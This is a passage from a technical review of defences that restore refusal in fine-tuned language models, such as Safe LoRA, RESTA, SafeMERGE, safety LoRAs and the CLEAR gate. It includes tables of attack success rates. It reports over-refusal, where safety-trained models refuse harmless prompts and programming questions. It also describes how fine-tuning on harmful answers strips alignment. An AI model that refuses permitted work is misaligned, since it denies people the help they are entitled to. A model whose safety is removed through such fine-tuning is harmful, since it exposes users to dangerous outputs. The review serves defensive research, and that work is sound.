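| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 81.2% / 52.3% | 86.8% / 50.2% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% / 40.6% | 85.0% / 54.6% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.8% / 71.5% | 84.4% / 49.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

CSULoRA is the only method in the table that restored refusal on both models. It removed 40% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning on Llama and none on Gemma. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but failed completely on Llama with the same threshold of 0.5. Removing ten layers barely helped either model, which suggests that the earlier success of Safe Pruning LoRA depended on its training set-up.

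The comparison favours CSULoRA in that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the other methods with default or recommended settings, whereas Hsu and colleagues had adjusted the number of projected layers to suit the model and data. A tuned threshold might have improved Safe LoRA's result on Llama, though not having to tune one is part of CSULoRA's appeal. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the ASR again depends on a search for refusal phrases.

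CSULoRA improves the correction but relies on the same assumption. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues concede that V may mix safety with other things the model learned. Their method also keeps the first block in full whether it strengthens or reverses the alignment training, so a harmful update along V's directions would remain.

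## Adding a safety vector or merging with a safe model: RESTA and SafeMERGE

Safe LoRA and the methods that followed it remove or shrink parts of the task update. RESTA leaves the update in place and adds a correction that moves the model towards refusal. SafeMERGE mixes parts of the update with weights from extra safety training. Both rely on *task arithmetic*, which treats a behaviour as a difference between two sets of weights.

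### Behaviours as differences between weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, entry by entry. The result is a task vector τ. They then edit a model with weights θ by computing

θ + λτ,

where λ is a scaling factor that they choose on validation data. With λ = 1 and the original model as θ, this gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the model away from the behaviour, and adding two vectors can give one model both skills. In image classification, models with two added vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. With eight vectors the figure was 91.2%. Vectors from different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which may be why they interfered so little.

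One of their experiments was a precursor to the safety vector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the vector of weight changes from the pretrained model's weights. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

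### How RESTA builds its safety vector

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) applied the same subtraction to refusal. Their method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), appears to be the first to use a reusable safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) list two similar methods, both later than RESTA, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*.

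To keep instruction following out of the vector, Bhardwaj and colleagues subtract a deliberately degraded copy of the aligned model instead of the pretrained model. To make it, they wrote CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in the same 11 categories that Qi and colleagues had used. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, collected its answers to the questions, and picked 100 that GPT-4 judged unsafe. Training the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on those 100 questions and answers produced the degraded copy. The safety vector is

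δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_degraded.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that this training removes refusals but preserves the model's general usefulness, so the difference should consist mainly of refusal. That is probably only partly true, because similar training in the Safe LoRA experiments also made the same model worse at general questions.

To repair a fine-tuned model, RESTA computes

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γδ_safe.

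The reasoning is that fine-tuning made a useful change but also moved the model by −λδ_safe, where λ now stands for the unknown size of the damage. The repair adds γδ_safe, which leaves −(λ − γ)δ_safe. If γ is smaller than λ, some damage remains, and if γ is larger, the model moves past the aligned model toward refusal.

### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights. One controls how reliably it refuses, and the other how well it does a task. The aligned model is (2, 0). Fine-tuning moves it to (1, 2), so it learns the task but loses half of its refusal. The degraded copy is (0, 1), because training it to answer everything also made it slightly better at the task. The safety vector is

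(2, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1),

and adding it with strength γ gives (1 + 2γ, 2 − γ).

With γ = 0.5, the repaired model is (2, 1.5). It refuses as much as the aligned model did but has lost a quarter of the learning. With γ = 1, it is (3, 1). It has lost half of the learning and refuses more requests than the aligned model did, perhaps including harmless ones.

Suppose another task takes the model to (0, 2). Here γ = 0.5 gives only (1, 1.5), and fully restoring refusal requires γ = 1, so no single strength suits both tasks. If the safety vector were (2, 0), restoring refusal would not reduce task accuracy, but the two tasks would still need different strengths.

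### Dropping part of the task update

RESTA can also remove part of the task update before adding the safety vector, using drop and rescale (DARE), a method from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). DARE sets a random share p of the update's entries to zero and divides the others by 1 − p. An entry d becomes d/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its average value is still d, and the average output of each layer stays the same. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the update's entries in many fine-tuned models with little loss of performance. DARE failed after continued pretraining, which changed weights by about 0.03, compared with at most about 0.002 in ordinary fine-tuning.

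Bhardwaj and colleagues drop 30% of the entries, reasoning that fewer will then work against the safety vector. But the rescaling enlarges the surviving entries to compensate, so there is little reason to expect much less damage on average. On CatQA, the average share of unsafe responses after LoRA fine-tuning fell from 33.6% to 31.5% with DARE alone, to 13.2% with the safety vector alone, and to 12.2% with both.

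### Results across tasks and languages

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They made one safety vector for each kind of fine-tuning and used γ = 0.5 for every task. The table shows the percentage of CatQA responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe when DARE was not used. For the aligned model, it was 2.2%.

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, plain → RESTA | Full fine-tuning, plain → RESTA | Task score with LoRA: aligned → plain → RESTA |
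|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 36.0% → 15.0% | 28.9% → 7.1% | 61.4 → 65.0 → 64.2 |
| Hindi instructions | 21.2% → 6.2% | 8.0% → 1.3% | 35.6 → 41.5 → 40.6 |
| English instructions | 33.2% → 13.5% | 34.0% → 9.4% | 87.0 → 90.0 → 89.0 |
| Code | 46.4% → 20.9% | 27.0% → 3.9% | 11.6 → 15.9 → 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 31.1% → 10.5% | 12.9% → 1.8% | 22.7 → 26.4 → 26.4 |

The same vector helped on all five tasks, which supports the claim that it can be reused on one base model. With LoRA, the repair was incomplete, and the code model still answered a fifth of the harmful questions. The repair lowered task scores by at most a third of the gain from fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, RESTA changed task scores by less than a point. A stronger correction might have worked better with LoRA. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ on a model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, its task score stayed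 close to the original up to γ = 1, while its safety rose to about the level of the aligned model.

The 100 questions used to build the safety vector come from CatQA, so results on other test sets are better evidence of its effect. On three of those sets, adding the vector with DARE reduced the average share of unsafe responses after LoRA fine-tuning from 18.6% to 5.1%. The aligned model's average was 1.5%.

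The vector also reduced unsafe responses to harmful questions in other languages, though less effectively. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, models fine-tuned with LoRA on Chinese or English instructions gave unsafe responses to 53.6% of questions on average, and RESTA lowered this to 27.4%. On a Chinese translation, it lowered the rate from 55.1% to 37.8%. The aligned model's rates were 10.2% on the Vietnamese questions and 15.3% on the Chinese ones. The paper also reports results for fully fine-tuned models on the Chinese questions, but the RESTA values are identical to those for the LoRA models on the Vietnamese questions, so one set is probably a copying error.

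Bhardwaj and colleagues do not measure over-refusal. Their task tests would reveal little of it, because most of the questions are multiple-choice, coding or mathematics problems with nothing in them to make a cautious model refuse.

### SafeMERGE corrects only some layers

RESTA adds its vector to every layer the vector covers, including layers where fine-tuning did no harm. *SafeMERGE*, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, describes a more selective method. They start by training a second LoRA on the aligned model, using harmful prompts paired with safe responses from a public collection. They train versions on between 100 and 2,500 examples and keep the safest one. A developer has to do this only once for each aligned model.

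SafeMERGE then applies Safe LoRA's test to each layer of the task LoRA. If the cosine similarity between the update and its projection is at least the threshold τ, the layer's update stays as it is. Otherwise SafeMERGE replaces it with

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

With α = 0.8, such a layer keeps four-fifths of its task update and gains one-fifth of the safety update. Safe LoRA would replace the whole task update with its projection.

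As in Safe LoRA, the test doesn't account for an update's sign, so it can't detect updates opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues write that it detects both opposed and perpendicular ones. The correction is less prone to this problem because it comes from real safety training.

They tested four models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, with thresholds from 0.65 to 0.75. SafeMERGE merged 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The baselines included RESTA, Safe LoRA, and mixing 2,500 safety examples into the task data. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of responses to the DirectHarm prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe:

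| Model and task | Aligned | Plain LoRA | Mixed-in examples | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 26.0% / 7.5% | 24.9% / 7.5% | 26.2% / 10.2% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2% / 5.0% | 72.6% / 12.5% | 71.2% / 12.2% | 57.1% / 5.8% | 71.4% / 10.7% | 72.2% / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.4% / 12.5% | 74.2% / 11.9% | 77.9% / 15.1% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
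| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.4% / 11.3% | 78.8% / 23.5% | 78.5% / 11.8% | 75.7% / 10.3% | 78.3% / 16.7% | 79.0% / 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 72.7% / 13.7% | 60.7% / 18.8% | 74.4% / 22.3% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 77.8% / 12.5% | 56.3% / 18.3% | 78.1% / 19.4% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task accuracy and made every model much safer than plain LoRA did. The merged Llama-3.1 and Qwen models were even safer than the aligned models they started from. That extra safety must come from the added safety training, so the results for these models reflect both restored and strengthened refusal. The safety training also gives SafeMERGE an advantage over Safe LoRA, which uses no safety data. The fairest comparison is with mixing safety examples from the same collection into the fine-tuning data. SafeMERGE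 was at least as safe as this method in every row of the table, with slightly higher accuracy.

RESTA did much worse here than in its original tests. On Llama-2 and PubMedQA, it was the safest method but lost 15.5 of the 17.4 points that fine-tuning had gained. Djuhera and colleagues could not get the original harmful data, so they rebuilt the safety vector from other collections. In nearly every row, RESTA ends up close to the aligned model in both accuracy and safety, as if the merge had removed most of the task update. The original tests don't show this pattern, so the difference may come from the implementation.

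To check their test for selecting layers, Djuhera and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance. On Llama-3.1 and GSM8K, accuracy fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of responses were unsafe. Ao and colleagues had found that distance selected layers better than cosine similarity, so the best measure may depend on what happens to the selected layers. Merging only eight layers made the models much safer, but the experiments didn't include merging eight random layers for comparison.

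The SafeMERGE paper chose its thresholds on the test sets. For Llama-3.1, choosing the threshold on separate validation data gave a value of about 0.7 and similar results. The results on three further telecommunications tasks are more convincing, because α stayed at 0.7 and each model used the same threshold for all three. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, SafeMERGE's accuracy was never more than 0.7 points below that of plain LoRA. Unsafe responses on DirectHarm fell from 12.3–36.7% to 5.9–12.6%. The evaluation does not cover jailbreaks or over-refusal, though other researchers later measured SafeMERGE's over-refusal.

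### Merging whole models

A developer with no safety data and no pretrained weights can still average the fine-tuned model with the aligned one. Farn and colleagues compute

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned,

with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. Rearranging gives θ_aligned + λ(θ_fine-tuned − θ_aligned), so the method simply multiplies the task update by λ. In the two-weight example, λ = 0.5 takes the fine-tuned model from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1) and halves both the damage and the learning.

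Real models often did better than that. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three models on reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use, and chose λ by task performance alone. Medical training raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AdvBench from 0.0% to 30.1%, and merging lowered it to 0.3%. The model's answers scored 0.524 for similarity to doctors' answers before fine-tuning, 0.571 after it and 0.574 after merging. On reasoning, merging raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.2% and lowered ASR on HEx-PHI from 12.4% to 6.4%. Plain fine-tuning had apparently changed these models more than the task required.

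The other results are less striking than the medical one. Gemma-2-2B lost little safety on any task, so merging had little to repair. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 9.1% to 17.9% after reasoning training, and merging lowered it only to 12.3%. *SafeMERGE* tests this approach and reports much larger losses of accuracy, but its printed formula adds half of the aligned weights to the fine-tuned weights instead of averaging the two, so the test is weak evidence against Farn and colleagues' method.

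Some specialist models never had safety training, so there is no earlier aligned state to return to. Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, consider models that developers trained on medicine or finance directly from the pretrained Llama-3-8B. Their method, MergeAlign, computes

θ_pretrained + (θ_domain − θ_pretrained) + (θ_aligned − θ_pretrained).

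For these models, it is probably an advantage that the alignment vector also brings instruction following.

On a set of adversarial prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 29.7% to 98.3% for the medical model and from 53.0% to 97.9% for the financial model. The ordinary aligned model reached 98.8%. Average accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.3% on medicine and from 74.5% to 74.1% on finance, but some individual results changed more. Accuracy on one set of financial questions fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, while the score on a financial sentiment test rose from 65.6% to 74.3%. Preference training with LoRA raised the medical model's share of safe responses only to 45.8%, though Thakkar and colleagues used a small dataset for it.

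### When addition fails

Adding two vectors works only if neither interferes with the other's effect. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), a study of models that connect images and text, calls this condition weight disentanglement. A disentangled safety vector would change only the responses to harmful prompts. Thakkar and colleagues found that, with Qwen2.5, MergeAlign made a coding model safer with little effect on its code, but made a mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. More elaborate merging rules don't reliably help. When Djuhera and colleagues tried TIES, which trims small entries and resolves conflicts of sign, Llama-2's accuracy on PubMedQA fell to 55.2%, the same as before fine-tuning. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still describes interference between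 vectors as a problem researchers are working on.

Even without interference, one fixed strength doesn't suit every model, because fine-tuning does more damage on some tasks than on others. RESTA's γ of 0.5 was nearly enough for the Hindi model and far too little for the code model. Too much strength can also make a model less fluent. To avoid this, *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) used a strength of 0.5 for Chinese, Russian and Thai, but 0.3 for German and Japanese, in its experiments with a related safety method. Developers can tune the strength for each model, but they then need data to test it, as with Safe LoRA's threshold.

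A safety vector can't be added to a model with a different architecture, because each entry in the vector needs a matching weight. Even when the architectures match, the vector may not transfer, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. An entry that strengthens refusal in one network may then change an unrelated unit in the other. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models that came from the same pretrained weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA only on Llama-2-7B-Chat and left transfer to other language models for future work.

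## Training safety as a separate LoRA, and whether safety can be separated at all

SafeMERGE trains a LoRA on safe responses and mixes it into the layers where a task update looks unsafe. A developer might prefer to keep such a LoRA whole, so they could add it to a finished model or remove it later. This would work well only if refusal depends on a small part of the weights that training can change without disturbing the rest. Two groups published evidence for this in 2025, and another published evidence against it.

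### The safety tax

A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Training a model to do this often weakens its refusals, even if it was already aligned, so developers commonly add a round of safety training at the end. That round can make the model worse at mathematics, science and code, a loss researchers call the *safety tax*.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) suggests a cause for the "safety tax", a term from an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues for the reasoning ability a model loses in safety training. Other research had traced refusal to one or a few directions, but full safety training changes the weights in many. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the update's *stable rank*, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest square. The stable rank is 10 for an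 update with ten equal singular values and near 1 when a single value dominates. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the full safety update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. If the extra directions cause the damage to reasoning, a low-rank LoRA should avoid most of it.

### A refusal LoRA on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on three open models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The safety training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. They trained either all the weights for five epochs or a LoRA for ten. The LoRA had rank 1 and covered only the MLP layers, which process each token's activation separately.

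At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds b(a·x), times a constant, to a layer's output. The vector b is fixed, and the amount added is proportional to how far the input x points along the direction a.

Llama Guard 3 classified the safety of responses to 310 StrongREJECT requests and to harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (science questions) and two sets of programming tasks. In the plotted results, full training made the models much safer but clearly worse at reasoning. The LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. With the LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on code and the Llama model slightly lower on AIME, while the smaller Qwen model improved.

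On the larger Qwen, rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. However, the training details list α as 16, so the constant α/r would be 16 at rank 1 and only 4 at rank 4. Rank 1 may have done well partly because its updates were multiplied by a larger constant. Adapting only the up-projection, the matrix that expands the activation inside each MLP layer, worked at least as well as adapting the whole MLP. Layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 worked better than earlier or later ones.

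Xue and Mirzasoleiman deliberately left out jailbreaks and report no over-refusal rate. Their results cover only plain harmful requests and difficult problems, not the borderline requests that could reveal excessive caution.

### Training on safety data alone

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tried a similar method on ordinary aligned models. Developers usually mix general examples into safety training to protect the model's other abilities, and have to search for a good ratio of general to safety examples. Mou and colleagues instead trained a LoRA only on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. They compared it with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on that data plus 12,000 general examples.

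The table gives ASR on the WildJailbreak prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 2, then accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Before | Full, safety data only | Full, mixed data | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% / 70.4% / 71.2% | 0.1% / 67.2% / 60.4% | 16.3% / 68.8% / 61.4% | 7.8% / 69.5% / 70.2% |
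| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% / 54.5% / 45.8% | 0.1% / 9.3% / 32.6% | 15.3% / 63.4% / 42.0% | 0.5% / 53.5% / 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% / 56.8% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 6.3% / 0.4% | 29.4% / 55.5% / 14.4% | 7.2% / 53.4% / 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6% / 75.5% / 74.8% | 0.1% / 45.2% / 59.4% | 14.5% / 74.7% / 65.4% | 6.1% / 73.3% / 71.0% |

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and on Llama, the LoRA lowered accuracy by at most one point on either test. Mistral and the larger Qwen lost between two and four points on MMLU or mathematics. In every row, the LoRA gave a lower ASR than full training on mixed data. The kind of safety training also mattered. With DPO instead of supervised refusals, a LoRA lowered the smaller Qwen's ASR only to 29.4%.

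After full safety training, Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU, below the 25% that guessing would give on four options. Forgetting can hardly explain a score that low. An answer counted as correct only if it began with the right letter, and Mou and colleagues found on inspection that the fully trained models often refused harmless instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that their fully trained models often refused programming questions, unless the test began the answer for them. Some of the safety tax is therefore over-refusal, which a developer might fix without restoring any lost skill. An over-refusal rate for the LoRA models would have been useful, but Mou and colleagues don't report one.

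They call the LoRA a plug-and-play safety patch. To test this, they split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group after another. Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8% and finally 1.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. Full DPO on the same sequence ended with an ASR of 8.7% and lowered the MMLU score by nearly ten points. The experiment suggests that one model can be patched repeatedly, but it doesn't test whether a developer can move the patch from that model to a different fine-tuned version.

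### Why a small update might spare other abilities

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model, a single matrix W that has learned a base task and then trains on a safety task. Inputs for each task carry a signal in certain directions and weak noise in all others. The signal directions of the two tasks are perpendicular. The expected error on the safety task is

s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²,

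where Θ is the correct matrix for the safety task, P projects onto that task's signal directions, and s and σ are the strengths of signal and noise.

The second term causes forgetting. Everything W learned for the base task lies in the noise directions of the safety task, where it only turns noise into error. Full training removes all of this learning if it runs to the end, even when the noise is weak.

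A LoRA of rank r can't remove everything. If the safety task needs rank q, the LoRA uses q of its r directions to learn it. It can use the remaining r − q to delete the strongest directions of the base task. As long as the safety signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the error on the base task is at most about

C(r − q)/D,

where C is the error of a matrix that knows nothing about the base task and D is the stable rank of the base task's matrix.

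Suppose that matrix has 100 equal singular values and safety requires rank 1. A rank-1 LoRA does no damage, while a rank-5 LoRA deletes four of the 100 directions, which gives an error of 4% of C. If the base task had only four equal singular values, the same rank-5 LoRA would erase the task. A LoRA should therefore work best when safety requires few directions and the ability we want to keep uses many.

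The model assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it can't be evidence that they do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also don't measure the stable rank of reasoning. As a check, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and found that the LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and three tests of instruction following. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does. But the LoRAs of Mou and colleagues worked well on larger models that weren't reasoning models either, so model size or the choice of tests may explain the failure instead.

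### How orthogonality was measured

Mou and colleagues tried to measure the separation. For each weight matrix, they decomposed the original weights W₀ and the safety update ΔW, and kept the eight strongest input directions of each. They then recorded the largest inner product between any direction from W₀ and any from ΔW, which is 0 if all the pairs are perpendicular. Even in the five matrices with the most overlap, this value was typically below 0.1 for the LoRA, while for full fine-tuning it was generally above 0.4. LoRAs trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety LoRA did, and they reduced general performance more.

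The LoRA's overlap of less than 0.1 is not far above chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64, or 0.016, and the largest of many such values will be several times that. The large overlap from full fine-tuning is more informative.

Low overlap with the strongest directions also doesn't guarantee that the update leaves other behaviour unchanged. Suppose W₀ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that its strongest input direction is (1, 0). An update with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2) responds only to the second direction, so its overlap with the strongest one is zero. But for the input (1, 1), the output changes from (3, 1) to (3, 3). Mou and colleagues' derivation rules out this interference only if W₀ maps the update's input directions to zero, and a trained square matrix normally maps no direction to zero.

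The activation measurements are better evidence. The LoRA shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though its weight changes were larger in most layers. Its effect was therefore selective, regardless of the angle between the matrices.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman made a similar comparison on their largest model and found that the LoRA overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full training did. When they removed the part of the update along the original weights' 64 strongest input or output directions, safety fell, and they had to enlarge the rest of the update to compensate. Some of the refusal evidently depended on directions that the original model used heavily.

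### Testing whether safety has directions of its own

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested the assumption behind methods such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA that safety has a distinct subspace in a model's weights. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their first candidate for this subspace was the strongest directions of the difference between aligned and pretrained weights. They also tried the weight change from training the pretrained model only on safe responses.

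They first trained each model on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers. From each update they kept only the part along the candidate directions. As a control, they kept the part along the same number of random directions, a comparison missing from the Safe LoRA experiments. The candidate directions held no more of either update than the random ones did, but what they held had a larger effect. For Llama-2-7B, with a quarter of the directions kept:

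| Version of the update | Mathematics accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness (1 to 5) after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 |
| Part along alignment directions | 24% | 2.34 |
| Part along random directions | 23% | 1.91 |
| Whole update | 30% | 3.41 |

Changes along the alignment directions increased harmfulness considerably and mathematical performance slightly. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions strongly affects behaviour, whether good or bad. This undermines Safe LoRA's rationale that the part of an update along these directions is safe to keep. Safe LoRA's measured successes remain valid, but they may come from its formula shrinking the update.

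The researchers then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, so that they made up 20% of it, and removed the part of the update along the candidate directions. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if those directions carried the harm. Accuracy also fell faster than when they removed random directions. The exact figures are hard to use because the tables for this experiment have the previous experiment's caption, and their scores rise where the text describes a fall.

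Ponkshe and colleagues next looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights by comparing whole updates. They took the strongest k directions of one update as the columns of Q and the strongest m of another as the columns of R, and computed

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m).

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular sets of directions and 1 when one set contains the other. Random sets of k and m directions in d dimensions have an average overlap of max(k, m)/d, so two sets of 20 directions in a 100-dimensional space overlap by 0.2 by chance. Alignment and harmful training push refusal in opposite directions, so a safety subspace should appear as a strong overlap between their updates. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the strongest overlap was between mathematics and harmful training. With the models trained on safe responses alone, the strongest overlap was between mathematics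 and safety training.

The last experiment applied the same measure to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems.

The weight experiments gave the same result for a model trained with DPO. In two of the Qwen models, projection left general knowledge and over-refusal almost unchanged, so the results aren't just due to broken models. But the models trained on safe responses alone are a weak test of safety. This training lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the aligned version, so the resulting weight difference can't contain much refusal behavior.

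### Which claims conflict and which can both be true

Papers disagree about whether the strongest directions of an alignment update are specific to safety. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA depend on directions chosen as safety-related, and Mou and colleagues describe safety as "decoupled" into its own subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments are good evidence against that description for linear subspaces, at least in models of the size they tested. The experiments are also evidence against the idea that a projection can remove the harmful part of an update without weakening the useful part.

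This doesn't contradict the success of a refusal LoRA. Ponkshe and colleagues examined directions found in full updates and did not train a safety LoRA. Many different updates can make a model refuse, and a developer needs only one that does little damage, even if it shares directions with other behaviors.

Ponkshe and colleagues say their findings are also compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Changing activations along one direction can control refusal in a given model even if that direction also affects other behavior and shifts during fine-tuning. The overlap measure Ponkshe and colleagues use would also barely detect a difference in a single direction. If harmful and harmless prompts shared 199 of 200 directions, the overlap would be 0.995.

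The two findings on orthogonality are compatible because Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with one another. A safety update can avoid the strongest directions of the original weights and still share directions with a mathematics update. Overlap between updates matters more for a detachable adapter, which has to work alongside whatever task update the developer has trained. Xue and Mirzasoleiman came closest to this situation, since their models had learned to reason before the safety training began, but they trained each LoRA on the model that would use it. Moving an adapter between fine-tuned models, or transplanting weights to see whether refusal moves with them, would test separability more directly.

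### Adjusting the adapter for each prompt

If safety has no directions of its own, a developer can still limit the damage by using the safety adapter only when a prompt calls for it. *CLEAR* (2026) presents a method of this kind. A small network called the gate gives each prompt x a score g(x) between 0 and 1, and each adapted layer computes

(W + g(x)ΔW)h,

where h is the activation entering the layer and ΔW is the safety LoRA. If the original output is 3 and the adapter would add 4, a score of 0.05 gives 3.2 and a score of 0.95 gives 6.8.

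The model first reads the prompt with the adapter off. The gate averages the activations from three middle and later layers and computes the score. The score then stays fixed for the whole response, so it can't rise if the response turns harmful halfway through.

Training uses about 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, including harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks. The gate learns to classify them, with extra weight on the deceptive ones. A second loss compares each harmful prompt u with each harmless prompt v in a batch:

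max(0, m − (g(u) − g(v))).

With a margin m of 0.7, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of zero, while scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.5. Pairs that the gate confuses add more to the loss. The LoRA trains at the same time, but only on harmful prompts with safe responses.

The next table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and with a LoRA that is always on. The over-refusal rates come from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones:

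| Model and method | HarmBench ASR | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain LoRA | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |
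| Gemma-2-2B, plain LoRA | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

On Llama, CLEAR avoided most of the loss in mathematics and refused fewer harmless prompts than the other two methods, though it had the lowest MMLU score of the four versions. On Gemma, it avoided less than half of the loss in mathematics and had the highest over-refusal. The plain LoRA lost more than eight points on GSM8K in both models, a much higher safety tax than Mou and colleagues found, so training safety as a LoRA does not always prevent the tax. The gate may not explain all of the difference between CLEAR and the plain LoRA, because CLEAR's adapter trains only on harmful prompts and the description of the plain LoRA includes no such limit. Running CLEAR's adapter at full strength on every prompt would have separated the effect of the gate from that of the training data.

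In tests on four Qwen2.5 models, CLEAR lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench to 2.0% or less and hardly changed mathematics scores. Its gate, which scores each prompt to set the adapter's strength, scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 78% of the time in the smallest model and 96% in the largest. In the smallest model, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.09, so the adapter ran at nearly the same strength for both. That model's mathematics score still rose slightly, which suggests that the adapter itself did little harm there.

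CLEAR relies on harmful prompts producing recognisably different activations, not on a safety subspace in the weights. Its gate can detect nonlinear differences, so activations from harmful and harmless prompts can overlap as much as Ponkshe and colleagues found and still be distinguishable.

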